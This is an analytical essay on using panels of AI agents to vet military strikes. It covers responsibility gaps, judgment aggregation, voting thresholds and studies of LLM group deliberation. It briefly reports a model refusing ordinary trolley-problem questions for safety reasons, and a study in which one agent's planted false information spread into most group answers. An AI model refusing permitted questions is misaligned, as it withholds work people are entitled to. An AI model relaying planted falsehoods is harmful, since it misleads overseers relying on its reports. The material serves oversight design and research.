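Designers can often shrink a responsibility gap by having the parties act in turn. Shi's *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (2023) notes that counterfactual responsibility depends on the order of decisions, because someone who acts later knows what the others did and may be able to prevent a harm they could not have prevented earlier.

The order in which agents decide also affects who is responsible. Jiang and Naumov imagine a dance team that must send a man and a woman in matching colours to an opening ceremony. Ann, Bob and Charles each own red, white and blue costumes, forget to coordinate, and turn up in three different colours. None of them could have guaranteed a match, so nobody is responsible. If Ann had dressed first and the men had known her choice, either man could have matched her, and both would be responsible for a failure to match. If she had dressed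 last, she could have matched one of them, and she alone would be responsible.

Turn-taking does not always make an agent responsible when a panel of three decides by binding majority. If the first two agents disagree, the third decides and is responsible for the outcome. Sometimes the second is responsible too. For example, if the first approves a strike and the other two refuse, the second could have guaranteed the strike by approving. But if the first two agree, the third vote makes no difference, and nobody is responsible. This includes every unanimous decision, the kind people are most likely to trust.

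Turn-taking also cannot remove existing diffusion. Jiang and Naumov point out that if two agents could each have prevented the harm when everyone moved at once, each still has the same strategy when they move in order. If all three members of a panel hold vetoes, three parties will therefore be responsible for every strike, whatever the order of voting.

### Is shared responsibility a fault?

Diffusion is hard to avoid whenever more than one party has real power. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) consider procedures in which agents act in turn and see all the earlier moves. They prove that any such procedure without diffusion is an elected dictatorship, and that if there are only two agents, one of them must be a dictator from the start. For example, if the US President vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible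 for the bill's failure, because the President could have signed it and Congress could have overridden the veto. Before the Constitution, under the Articles of Confederation, Congress decided alone and had no President to share responsibility with.

The result for two agents applies to the warehouse case if the panel counts as a single party. Under the consent rule, the panel and the officer can each stop a strike, so they share responsibility for one that goes ahead. If each adjudicator agent counts separately, only the officer is responsible, because no single agent could have blocked the majority. An officer who wants to spread the blame therefore has a reason to describe the panel as a single party. The officer would then be sharing blame with a panel that probably cannot bear any.

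Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, take a more favourable view of shared responsibility. They say a procedure has "k-oversight" if at least *k* agents are responsible for every harmful outcome. Each of those agents had a chance to prevent the harm, so the others did not have to be reliable. In one of their examples, a company with six factories uses a single AI agent to decide which of three lakes each factory dumps its waste into. The fish in a lake die if all four factories on its shore use it. Because AI agents make mistakes, the company replaces the single agent with three, each controlling two factories. Whenever fish die under this arrangement, two of the agents could have saved them.

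Two agents with three factories each would have done just as well. Mohsen and Naumov prove the general result that if any division of control over the decisions gives *k*-oversight, some division among only *k* agents does too. So a designer who wants two parties able to stop every wrongful strike does not need a third agent for that purpose. But *k*-oversight measures how many parties could have prevented a harm, not how likely they were to do it, so three agents with vetoes provide little protection if all three read the same misleading file.

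I think the two attitudes to diffusion apply at different times. Before a strike, it is good to have several parties who can stop it. Afterwards, each of them can blame the others, and if they expected this, they may have taken less care. Replacing people with programs does not remove this problem for the officer, who may still assume that one of the agents would have caught a mistake.

### Responsibility for leaving a gap

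If nobody is responsible for a harm, somebody may still be responsible for the fact that nobody is. For example, a conference reviewer who fails to review a paper is responsible, but if the paper never had a reviewer, the person who should have assigned one is responsible. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses this example to introduce second-order responsibility. An agent has second-order responsibility if nobody is counterfactually responsible for the harm and the agent could have guaranteed that somebody would be.

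The main illustration has two factories beside a river, each with enough waste to kill the fish. Factory A acts first and dumps its waste. Factory B can no longer save the fish, and A could not have guaranteed their survival, because B might have dumped its own waste, so nobody is responsible for the dead fish. But if A had held back, B would have been responsible for any deaths, so A has second-order responsibility.

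Third-order responsibility covers harms for which nobody has even second-order responsibility, and so on. Jiang and Naumov prove that if *n* agents each act once, in order, and the harm was avoidable, then somebody is responsible at order *n* or lower. Group responsibility instead blames the smallest group whose members could together have prevented the harm. Jiang and Naumov prefer higher-order responsibility because blaming a group lets its members blame each other.

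However, higher-order responsibility does not always single out one party. Suppose the adjudicator agents vote in turn, a majority vote is binding, and the first two approve. Either of those two could have refused, and someone would then have been responsible for any strike that followed. They therefore share second-order responsibility, and the circle of blame recurs at that level.

The idea is more useful for the people who write the rules. A commander who imposes a binding majority vote may have had no way to guarantee that this particular warehouse would be spared. But if they could have given an officer the final say, they could have guaranteed that someone would be responsible for what happened to it. An inquiry can fault the commander specifically for not doing so, even if the commander never heard of the warehouse.

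### Checking a large procedure

Three agents and an officer who each say yes or no can produce only 16 combinations of moves, few enough to check for gaps by hand. Each further yes-or-no participant doubles the number, so 40 participants can produce more than a trillion.

A formula can describe such a procedure far more briefly than a full table, but Jiang and Naumov show that checking the procedure for gaps or diffusion is still hard. A procedure has no gap if *for every* combination of moves that ends in harm, *there is* an agent with an alternative move such that, *for every* later move by the others, no harm follows. These three alternating conditions put the problem in a class that computer scientists call Π₃, and it is as hard as any problem in that class. Checking for diffusion is Π₂-complete, one level down. Checking that a procedure has neither gaps nor diffusion is also Π₂-complete,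 even though it includes the check for gaps. Most theorists believe that both classes contain problems much harder than large sudokus, whose solutions are quick to verify.

Mohsen and Naumov have a fast method for dividing control to achieve *k*-oversight, but it is fast only relative to the size of a complete diagram of the procedure. For a long chain of agents, that diagram may be too large to draw.

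These results concern the worst case, and a designer can avoid the difficulty. If one named person can always order or refuse the strike at a known step, there is no gap, however complicated the rest of the procedure is. This is a practical argument for giving a human the final say, separate from any moral one. This arrangement also prevents diffusion if that person's decision is final. But if someone else can object afterwards and the person must then overrule the objection, both can be responsible, as the President and Congress are when a vetoed bill fails.

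### Other tests of responsibility

The most common alternative to counterfactual responsibility is "seeing to it", which holds an agent responsible for an outcome if its own action makes that outcome unavoidable. *Responsible Mechanism Design* (Naumov, 2026) treats an agent as responsible if it meets either test. When every adjudicator agent has a veto, an agent that refuses sees to it that there is no strike, so the gap for refusals disappears. When the agents vote simultaneously and the majority decides, the gap remains because no single vote makes an outcome unavoidable.

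Mohsen and Naumov describe three people who vote by paper ballot on whether to spare a cat's life, with the majority deciding. All three vote to kill it. None could have saved the cat alone and none made its death unavoidable, but most people would say that all three are responsible. Under a "best-effort" test, they are, because each voter failed to take the action that would have done most to save the cat. But this test makes sense only when everyone acts once and at the same time, so it doesn't readily apply to a procedure in which the officer responds to the panel.

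*An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) had already argued that philosophers are too quick to conclude that nobody is responsible for a joint outcome. *Voids or Fragmentation*, also by Braham and van Hees, sets three requirements for responsibility. The person must be capable of acting intentionally and telling right from wrong. Their action must have been a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the outcome. They must also have had an alternative that was less likely to contribute to the outcome. They need not have been able to prevent it alone.

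Suppose three colonels replace the agents and two of them approve the strike. Two approvals are enough and one is not, so each approval was a necessary part of the pair. Each colonel could also have refused, so both are responsible, although neither is under Naumov and Tao's definition. Holding both responsible seems the better verdict. If the agents are AI programs again, the responsibility gap returns for a different reason, because the programs probably don't meet the agency condition.

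Under these conditions a procedure can avoid gaps without a dictator, but Braham and van Hees prove that it must allow responsibility to fragment, so that different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. Naumov gives the example of a professor who wants to hire a researcher in AI ethics. An assistant draws up a shortlist that leaves out everyone with a background in ethics, and the professor picks someone from it with no background in AI. Each is responsible for one of the new researcher's two deficiencies. Something similar could happen if one agent shortlists only targets close to homes and the officer chooses the target with the oldest intelligence.

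A panel that votes on each legal question separately can approve a strike that every member opposes, as the earlier example of three split votes showed. The philosopher Philip Pettit concluded that nobody is responsible in such cases. Braham and van Hees replied that there is no gap in responsibility if the members were free to vote untruthfully, since each could then have voted no on every question. In *The problem of no hands*, Duijf and Van De Putte work out the conditions under which gaps can still arise. Either way, the appeal to untruthful votes seems misplaced for adjudicator agents. The officer needs to know whether the agents think the warehouse is a military objective, and it would be perverse to hold an agent responsible because it answered honestly.

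### A final say without understanding

An officer who decides last is responsible under both the counterfactual test and the "seeing to it" test if the outcome is described as "a strike" or "no strike". This can change if the outcome is described as a *wrong* decision, meaning either a strike on a shelter full of families or a refusal to hit a real ammunition store. One of the officer's two options is certain to be right, but the officer may not know which. An officer who doesn't know is like Bob, who had to draw one of two straws without seeing which was long. That officer is responsible for the strike but not for its being a mistake.

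Naumov and Tao show that their theorem no longer holds exactly when agents' information is incomplete. There is no gap if, on every path, somebody at some point knows how to bring about each of the two outcomes. It is not enough for somebody to be able to bring about both but know how to bring about only one. In their example, Bob can concede the election that the straws are meant to decide, so he knows how to lose but not how to win. If he draws the losing straw, nobody is responsible for his defeat. The officer who knows only how to refuse is in a similar position.

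Suppose instead that the officer can order a new drone flight over the warehouse before deciding, and that the flight would reveal whether families live there. The officer then knows a strategy that guarantees the right decision, which is to order the flight and strike or refuse based on what it shows. If they skip the flight and decide wrongly, they are responsible for the mistake as well as the strike. So a designer who wants the officer to be responsible for errors has to provide a way to detect them, as well as the option to refuse.

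These models also leave out time. Naumov analyses the death of Elaine Herzberg, the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. In his simplified version, the human driver can brake or leave it to the autopilot, which can brake or hand control back to the driver, who then has a last chance to brake. If neither brakes, both are counterfactually responsible, but only the driver sees to it that the pedestrian dies. Naumov reports that Uber had designed the car to hand over control a few seconds before a collision, but the model gives a driver with two seconds to react the same power as one with two minutes.

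An armed force could exploit this by adding an officer's signature at the end of an otherwise automated process. Every strike would then have a responsible human on paper. Whether the officer had real control would depend on how much time they had to decide, what information they could see and what happened to officers who refused, none of which appears in a diagram of the order in which people and AI agents act.

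## Combining moral judgements by vote or by discussion

An officer with the final say still relies on what the panel reports, and the same three opinions can add up to opposite reports depending on how the software combines them. Suppose the adjudicator agents answer the two legal questions about the warehouse like this:

| | Military objective? | Civilian harm within the limit? | Strike permissible? |
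|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent is consistent, since it approves the strike only if it judges that both conditions hold. But the majority judgements are inconsistent, because two of the three agents judge that the warehouse is a military objective, two judge that the civilian harm is within the limit, and two judge that the strike is impermissible.

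The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in 1986 for courts with several judges. In one of their examples, a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. The three judges split just as the agents do here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, Philip Pettit gave the problem the broader name "discursive dilemma", because any group that needs a common position on linked questions can face it.

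### Why a cleverer voting rule does not help

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. They ask three things of a rule that turns individual answers into collective ones:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every combination of answers the members might give, as long as each member is consistent.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference which member gave which answers.
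- **Systematicity:** the group's answer to a question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

They also want the group's answers to be complete, consistent and closed under deduction, meaning that the group accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted. They prove that no rule can satisfy all these requirements.

The warehouse votes are enough to prove this for a panel of three. The claims that the warehouse is a military objective, that the harm is within the limit, and that the strike is impermissible each have exactly two supporters. Anonymity and systematicity together require the panel to treat equally popular claims alike, so it must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them is contradictory. Rejecting them is also contradictory, because the panel would then have to say that the warehouse is not a military objective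 and the harm is excessive, but the strike is permissible.

Franz Dietrich and Christian List later proved a similar result from weaker conditions. They dropped anonymity, let the rule treat different questions differently, and required only that the panel adopt any answer its members all share. When the questions are sufficiently linked, the only rules that meet these conditions are dictatorships, in which the group always adopts one member's answers, whatever the others think. A dictator in Naumov and Tao's sense, by contrast, may well listen to everyone else before deciding.

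Real groups get around the problem by giving something up. The problem doesn't arise for a panel whose disagreements are simple enough. List and Pettit describe a case in which the members can be lined up so that, on every question, everyone who answers yes stands to one side of everyone who answers no. If the number of members is odd, the one in the middle agrees with the majority on every question, so the majority's answers are as consistent as that member's. The warehouse agents can't be lined up this way, because whichever of them stood in the middle would be alone in its answer to one of the questions.

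Another way to guarantee consistency among three linked claims is to accept only those that more than two-thirds of the members support. In the warehouse case no claim has that much support, so the panel takes no position on any of them. List and Pettit expect that a group working this way could rarely get much done. A targeting panel may be a partial exception, since taking no position can mean that there is no strike, but a medic with one operating table cannot wait for the agents to agree.

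Computer scientists face a related problem when they merge conflicting databases or sensor readings. The Stanford entry connects their work to voting through "distance-based" procedures. In a simple version, the panel adopts the consistent set of answers with the fewest differences from its members' answers. In the warehouse case, this produces a three-way tie between the agents' own sets of answers. Each set differs from the other two in a total of four answers, while a set of all noes differs from the three agents' sets in a total of five.

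### Voting on the reasons or on the strike

The most practical remedy is to give up systematicity and choose which questions the panel votes on. Under premise-based voting, the panel votes on the two legal questions and software derives the verdict, which approves the warehouse strike. Under conclusion-based voting, the panel votes only on the strike itself and rejects it.

These methods make different mistakes. An agent that approves the strike has accepted both premises, so any strike that wins a majority on the conclusion also wins one on each premise. Premise-based voting therefore approves every strike that conclusion-based voting would, and some others besides. Suppose, for this comparison only, that each agent is right 80% of the time on each question separately, and that all the errors are independent. The chances of approval are then:

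| The true situation | Voting on premises | Voting on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 80% | 70% |
| Only one holds | 9% | 7% |
| Neither holds | 1% | 0.5% |

Voting on premises approves many more lawful strikes and slightly more unlawful ones. Whether that is better overall depends on how many proposed strikes are lawful and on how much worse it is to kill the wrong people than to forgo a lawful strike. The figures will also change if agents often make the same mistakes, as seems likely.

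Premise-based voting is easier to explain afterwards. If a premise-based panel approves the strike, its operators can point to a majority on each legal requirement. If a conclusion-based panel refuses it, its operators cannot name any requirement that a majority thought unmet. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because two agents still each found a reason not to strike, even though their reasons differed. An officer who learned that one colleague doubted the target and another feared for people living nearby would hardly find it reassuring that their worries were different.

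List and Pettit also point out that people disagree about which claims are basic and which should follow from them. "Military objective", for example, combines two questions, whether the warehouse contributes to enemy action and whether destroying it would bring an advantage. Voting on these separately could turn a refusal into an approval without any agent changing its mind. In the extreme case, as in the earlier example with three questions, the panel approves a strike that every agent opposes.

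If the officer decides last and freely, the officer is responsible for a strike even when most of the agents rejected it. This holds whether or not such votes leave a void in responsibility, which philosophers dispute. But the officer's blame depends on what the screen showed. If it showed only that both conditions had passed by two votes to one, the officer could not have known that two agents opposed the strike. Much of the blame for a wrongful attack would then belong to whoever chose the voting rule and discarded the rest of the voting table. Because killing is irreversible, it is safer to have the agents vote on the conclusion and to report their answers on the premises with the result. The officer can then look into agent 2's objection about the neighbours and agent 3's objection about the building.

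### Agents with different moral theories

The agents discussed so far apply the same rules but reach different answers. Designers might also give agents different moral theories, so that no single outlook dominates. One agent could judge acts by their overall results, as consequentialists do. Another could judge by duties that hold even when breaking them would do more good, and a third by care for the people most exposed to harm.

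Suppose the officer can strike the warehouse now, wait until night when the nearby streets are empty, or call the attack off. Waiting risks losing the target. The table gives each theory's score for each option and the designers' credence in each theory (their degree of belief that it is right). All the numbers are invented.

| Theory | Credence | Strike now | Wait until night | Call it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
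| Results | 45% | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Duty | 30% | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Care | 25% | 0 | 10 | 6 |

One method multiplies each theory's score for an option by the credence in that theory, then adds up the products. Waiting gets 7.75, and the other two options get 4.5 each. This method accounts for both how likely each theory is to be right and how much is at stake according to it. But it assumes that ten points of duty are worth ten points of results, and no one knows how to check that. If the duty theory's scores were ten times larger, its ranking of the options would be the same, yet calling off the attack would win by 31.5 to 26.65. A theory under which some act is infinitely wrong would decide every case involving that act, even if the designers thought the theory was almost certainly false.

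Voting avoids the problem of scale because it uses only the rankings. William MacAskill and other philosophers have proposed treating moral theories rather like voters. If each theory votes for its favourite option and votes are weighted by credence, striking now wins with 45%. If the options compete in pairs, waiting beats striking now by 55 to 45 and beats calling off the attack by 70 to 30. The winner depends on the voting system, so the designers still have to choose one, and Kenneth Arrow's theorem shows that with three or more options every system violates some plausible requirement. Voting also ignores intensity. A theory on which an option is slightly better than the others counts for as much as an equally credible theory on which that option is murder.

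Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested a moral parliament, in which imaginary delegates represent each theory in proportion to its credence. Delegates can bargain by giving way on matters they care little about in return for support on those they care about most. The outcome depends heavily on what happens if they fail to agree. If one theory would then be drawn at random, with chances equal to the credences, and its delegate would choose, that lottery is worth 6.25 to the results delegate, 4.75 to the duty delegate and 4.3 to the care delegate. All three do better by agreeing to wait. But if failure to agree means no strike, the duty delegate gets its favourite option by refusing every offer.

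Bargaining has a more serious problem in war, because a parliament that meets repeatedly can trade one case for another. The duty delegate might give way on this warehouse in return for a stricter decision about a bridge next week. That might be a sensible compromise for someone managing their own life, but the families beside the warehouse gain nothing from restraint at the bridge, and the law requires the attacker to justify each attack separately.

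A veto lets an agent applying one moral theory rule out options regardless of the other agents' judgements. It suits absolute prohibitions, such as the ban on deliberately attacking civilians, which no amount of military advantage is supposed to outweigh. The danger is that the agent with the veto forbids too much. If the duty agent objects to any strike that could foreseeably kill a civilian, it will block almost every attack in a town, and the other agents' judgements will rarely matter. In triage, an agent could veto every option, leaving the medic with no permitted action. A veto therefore works best when it covers a short written list of acts and the panel uses another method for everything else.

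The law of targeting already settles some of the questions on which moral theories disagree. An agent that approved an attack on civilians for its good results would be making a legal error, whether or not consequentialism is true. Moral theories have a larger role in deciding what counts as "excessive" harm, or whether to carry out a lawful strike.

### Combining ratings

Instead of yes or no, agents can give a score for how acceptable an act is. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, had several language models rate 42,501 everyday dilemmas from Reddit, an online forum, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each model rated every dilemma under five moral theories. The team then combined the ratings without knowing the right answers:

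1. Assume that each act is either acceptable or unacceptable under the theory in question, and make an initial guess at how each model rates acts of each kind.
2. Use those guesses and the models' ratings to calculate the probability that each act is acceptable.
3. Use the probabilities to re-estimate how each model rates acceptable and unacceptable acts.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers settle.

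A model has more influence if its ratings separate the two kinds of act clearly and consistently. To test the method, the team added a fake model that answered 0 or 1 at random. In a plain average, the fake model agreed with the group more closely than any real model did, probably because the real models mostly gave middling scores and its extreme answers shifted the average. The weighted method gave the fake model little influence.

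That protects the panel against noise but not against a shared mistake. Reliability here means fitting the pattern of the group's ratings, and Yuan and colleagues say they aim for coherence rather than correctness. In the warehouse case, an agent could lose influence because it was often the only one to notice things like washing lines.

The team also retrained the weakest model, Llama 2 13B, to follow the consensus on duty and on overall welfare. Its agreement with the group on duty rose from about 38 to 59 out of 100. The team takes such gains as a sign that the consensus contains coherent moral knowledge. The gains show that the consensus has a pattern a model can learn, but a consistent prejudice would also have such a pattern. When the team repeated this with four Llama models that disagreed widely, the retrained model's agreement with the group fell. There was in effect no consensus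 to learn, so it counts in the method's favour that it did not produce a false one.

The method combines the judgements of different models but produces a separate probability for each moral theory. The verdicts on duty and on overall welfare were the least alike of any pair. Someone would still have to reconcile these verdicts by weighing them, taking a vote, arranging a bargain or granting a veto.

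### What happens when agents talk first

Agents could also discuss a case before giving their verdicts. People who discuss moral dilemmas in groups tend to become more willing to harm one person for the benefit of many. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, tested whether language models do the same. They used GPT-4.1 and five models that anyone can download: Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ. Each model first considered a dilemma alone and rated how morally acceptable the proposed act was, from 1 to 7. Then two or three copies of the same model discussed it for six rounds, with instructions to work towards a shared judgement. Every copy gave a rating in each round and reflected privately at the end. The team ran each trial three times.

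Across all the models and dilemmas, groups gave higher ratings to harmful acts that served the greater good. The pooled shift was 0.31 in log-odds (standard error 0.046), so discussion multiplied the odds of a rating above any given level on the seven-point scale by about 1.4.

The shift came from "personal" dilemmas, in which the agent harms someone directly, for instance by pushing one person to save five. The shift in these dilemmas was 0.59, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8. Pairs and groups of three did not differ significantly. Keshmirian and colleagues found no significant shift in "impersonal" dilemmas, where the harm comes through a mechanism such as a railway switch. All six models shifted in the same direction on personal dilemmas. Gemma 3 shifted most, by 1.65. GPT-4.1 shifted least, by 0.57, and its shift was significant only in groups of three.

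The evidence for the shift in ratings is stronger than the evidence for any explanation of it. One study of human groups attributed their shift to greater sensitivity to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that the models differ from people and from one another, with some becoming more impartial and others readier to break moral rules. Their evidence for this is mixed. On a questionnaire designed to separate concern for consequences from respect for rules, the pooled answers changed significantly only for actions that did the most good and broke no rule, which doesn't suggest that the models became readier to break rules. On another scale, they report that groups became more impartial overall, but the estimates for impartiality are negative for five of the six models, while five of the six estimates for willingness to use harm as a means are positive.

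The result may not apply directly to the warehouse case. Launching a missile from a distance looks more like throwing a switch than pushing someone, so the impersonal dilemmas may be the better guide, and discussion made no clear difference on those. The classic dilemmas also state the outcome of each choice, while the officer has to guess. Some of the shift might come from having extra turns rather than from talking to other agents, because a group had six rounds to reconsider and a solo model did not. Still, a designer who had tested each agent alone and found it suitably cautious could not assume that three copies in discussion would be equally cautious.

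Searches up to December 2026 found no direct replication. One would be useful because the wording of a moral question can change a model's answer. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) re-examined a report that an OpenAI model trained to reason step by step was more utilitarian than one without that training. On the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway tram from five people towards one, the difference came largely from the wording. The model without the training often refused for safety reasons to answer a question that began "Should I...?". When asked whether the act was morally permissible, all four models tested converged on the utilitarian answer. Keshmirian and colleagues ran the same prompt three times, which cannot reveal an effect of wording.

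### Who is on the panel and who speaks first

Who sits on a panel can matter as much as whether its members discuss the case. In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) built a system called ADEPT, in which one OpenAI model, o3, played six characters with different ethical outlooks. The characters debated how a group of English hospitals should share 32 ventilators among 58 patients. After opening statements and rebuttals, each character voted by secret ballot for one of four policies.

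Zohny ran two debates, replacing the Catholic bioethicist and care ethicist from the first with a deontologist and a lawyer in the second. Both panels voted four to two for the same policy, which ranks patients by their chance of survival, draws lots only to break ties, and never takes a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. But of the four characters who sat on both panels, only the disability-rights advocate voted the same way twice. The nurse and the consequentialist first backed a policy that allowed doctors to reassign ventilators, then moved to the winning policy in the second debate. The virtue ethicist switched from it to a stricter ban on reassignment.

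The consequentialist's change is the most revealing. In the first debate, it calculated that reassigning ventilators would save six to nine more people. In the second, after the lawyer had joined, the facts of the case were the same, but it gave much more weight to lawsuits, lost public trust and distress among staff, and its calculation favoured the other policy. An officer who saw only the final calculation might think it was just arithmetic and not realise that the conversation had determined what went into it.

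The design can't establish Zohny's conclusion that the choice of perspectives can change the outcome. Each panel debated only once, and o3 ran with a setting that makes its answers vary from run to run, so rerunning the first panel might also have changed some votes. Even so, the ballot shows how designers can weight moral theories without stating a credence. With six equal votes, giving a seat to the lawyer and not to the care ethicist is a decision about how much care ethics should count.

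The evidence on speaking order is better. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025), GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash assigned blame in 1,000 everyday disputes, chosen because human readers had disagreed about them. In one arrangement, two models answered at the same time, read each other's reasons and answered again, for up to four rounds. GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 0.6% to 3.1% of disputes, while the other two changed theirs in 28% to 41%.

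When the models answered in turn, GPT-4.1 became the most likely of the three to follow the others' verdicts. Claude and GPT-4.1 agreed within the first round nearly 90% of the time when Claude went first, but only about 40% of the time when GPT-4.1 did. Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimate that each vote already cast for a verdict in the same round multiplied the odds of GPT-4.1 choosing it by about nine and the odds of Gemini choosing it by about five, but had almost no effect on Claude. The models are old and each debate ran only once, but with 1,000 disputes the overall pattern is probably not due to chance.

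Turn-taking can shrink a responsibility gap, but it also lets the agents copy one another. If the third agent usually follows the agent that spoke just before it, the officer gets something closer to two opinions than three. When the officer decides last, there is no responsibility gap to close, so the agents can vote without seeing one another's answers.

### Whether discussion makes a panel more accurate

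The usual argument for discussion is that agents can pool what they know and correct each other's errors. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the first claim in *The Deliberative Illusion*. They broke ethical disputes and news stories into short factual statements, gave each agent some of the statements and an initial position, and tracked which facts survived three rounds of discussion. As the agents' positions grew more alike, between 22% and 72% of the facts that mattered most to the judgement disappeared from their answers altogether.

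Some of that loss comes from rewriting, since an agent that rewrites its answer three times will drop details even without discussion. But copies of GPT-4.1 that went through three rounds on the news stories without seeing each other's answers lost only 19% of the critical facts, compared with 68% when they discussed them. General statements survived better than specific ones. In the warehouse case, "washing lines in the yard" might become "possible signs of civilian use" and then "some uncertainty about occupancy", by which point nobody would know what to look for in the next satellite image.

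Wan and colleagues tested whether the losses affected judgement by giving groups moral disputes that a single model had judged correctly with all the facts. The groups got 19.2% of them wrong. That figure probably overstates the harm done by discussion. The researchers selected only cases the single model had got right, so the groups could not do better than it, and any random slip would make them look worse. Each group member also began with only part of the evidence, whereas three agents reviewing a strike could all read the same file.

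A dishonest or compromised member is a further risk. When Wan and colleagues planted false information with one agent, 58.9% of the final answers contained it, although the same model had spotted every falsehood when it could read the whole article. After three rounds, a group of models from different companies kept about 60% of the critical facts, compared with 36% for a group of OpenAI models of different generations. Instructing agents to be stubborn kept their positions from converging but did little to preserve facts.

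*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested whether agents correct each other's errors. Small language models judged whether answers to problems in mathematics, science and general reasoning were right, with the correct answer for reference. In the debates, three agents gave verdicts, criticised each other's reasoning and revised their own for up to five rounds, with a majority vote if they still disagreed. No debate beat its strongest member working alone. The best debate, among three copies of Qwen3-4B, scored 87.04%, compared with 87.81% for one copy. The best debate between different models scored 3.29 percentage points below its strongest member.

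Laddha and colleagues suggest that a bare "correct" or "incorrect" gives agents little to discuss, so a confident mistake spreads more easily than a correction. Voting without discussion did slightly better. The best jury of three scored 89.61%, effectively the same as the best single judge (89.55%), because the strongest models tended to make the same mistakes.

These were small models marking answers against a key, using one style of debate. Judging whether a building is a military objective is at least somewhat similar, since there is usually a fact to get right. Judging whether harm is excessive has no key, and discussion might be worthwhile there even if it never raised a score, because it can bring up a consideration that one agent had missed. ADEPT's lawyer did that by arguing that no English legal authority supports taking a ventilator from one patient purely to give it to another.

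The evidence favours keeping both the discussion and the original votes. Each adjudicator agent could record its answer to every legal question, and the facts behind it, before seeing the other agents' answers. The agents could then discuss the case and vote again. Wan and colleagues propose a shared list of evidence that stays in place throughout the discussion, though they have not tested one. With the list and both sets of votes, the officer could see that agent 3 had opposed the strike because of the washing lines, and that it dropped the objection in the second round even though no one had explained the washing lines.

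## Choosing the vote threshold and checking for shared errors

A threshold rule approves an act when at least *k* of the *n* agents on a panel approve it, and someone has to choose *k*. With three agents, *k* can be one, two (a majority) or three (unanimity).

We can calculate the best *k* only for questions that have a right answer, so the calculation helps mainly with a panel's factual judgments, such as whether a building is a school. Suppose the strike is permissible if the building is an ammunition warehouse and impermissible if it is a school, and that each agent is right 80% of the time in both situations.

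### Condorcet's theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet published the classic argument for asking several judges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern version. It assumes that every voter has the same chance, above one half, of choosing the correct one of two answers. It also assumes that voters are independent, meaning that whether one is right gives no information about whether the others are. Under these conditions, the chance that a majority is right rises as an odd-sized group grows and approaches certainty.

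If agents make errors independently and are all equally accurate, the share of correct votes settles near their accuracy as more agents vote. When that accuracy is above half, the majority of a large group is therefore very likely to be right. For agents that are right 80% of the time, a majority vote of three agents is right in 89.6% of cases, of five in 94.2% and of nine in 98.0%.

### The cost of each kind of mistake

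The theorem treats all errors alike, but hitting a school is much worse than leaving an ammunition store standing. If the three agents' errors are independent, a majority vote approves 10.4% of impermissible strikes and refuses 10.4% of permissible ones. Requiring a unanimous vote means approving only 0.8% of impermissible strikes, since all three agents have to be wrong at once (0.2³). But it also means refusing 48.8% of permissible ones, because a single mistaken agent can block a strike (1 − 0.8³).

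Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, compare such rules by their expected loss:

*loss = false refusal rate + κ × false approval rate*

The false refusal rate is the share of permissible strikes that the rule refuses, and the false approval rate is the share of impermissible strikes that it approves. The cost weight κ combines how common impermissible proposals are with how bad each mistake is:

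*κ = (share of proposals that are impermissible × cost of a false approval) ÷ (share that are permissible × cost of a false refusal)*

Suppose one proposal in five is impermissible, and commanders regard a false approval as ten times as bad as a false refusal. Then κ is (0.2 × 10) ÷ (0.8 × 1), or 2.5. If a careless unit starts sending proposals and half of them are impermissible, κ rises to 10, although the agents and the commanders' moral judgement have not changed.

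For the warehouse panel, the loss is 0.104 + 0.104κ under majority rule and 0.488 + 0.008κ under unanimity. The two are equal when κ is 4, and unanimity is better above that. The crossover is at 4 because the rules differ only when exactly two agents approve, which happens four times as often with permissible strikes (38.4%) as with impermissible ones (9.6%). By the same reasoning, one approval should be enough if κ is below a quarter. If κ is above 64, a commander relying only on the votes should refuse every strike, because even three approvals would be too weak as evidence.

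Majority voting is therefore the best rule for this panel only if κ is between a quarter and 4. An engineer who chooses it by default has made a moral judgement about how bad it is to kill the wrong people, perhaps without noticing. The formula also uses an average for how bad each kind of mistake is, but a commander could reasonably set a higher κ for a building next to a playground than for an isolated shed.

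### When agents make the same mistakes

Secret voting does not make votes independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that voters who never influence one another can still err together if something influences them all, such as shared evidence or a shared way of thinking. So if three agents read the same file and one makes a mistake, the others will probably make it too.

Dietrich and List (2004) argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that in courtrooms and many expert panels, the truth affects the votes only through the evidence that everyone has seen, so a larger panel cannot make up for bad evidence.

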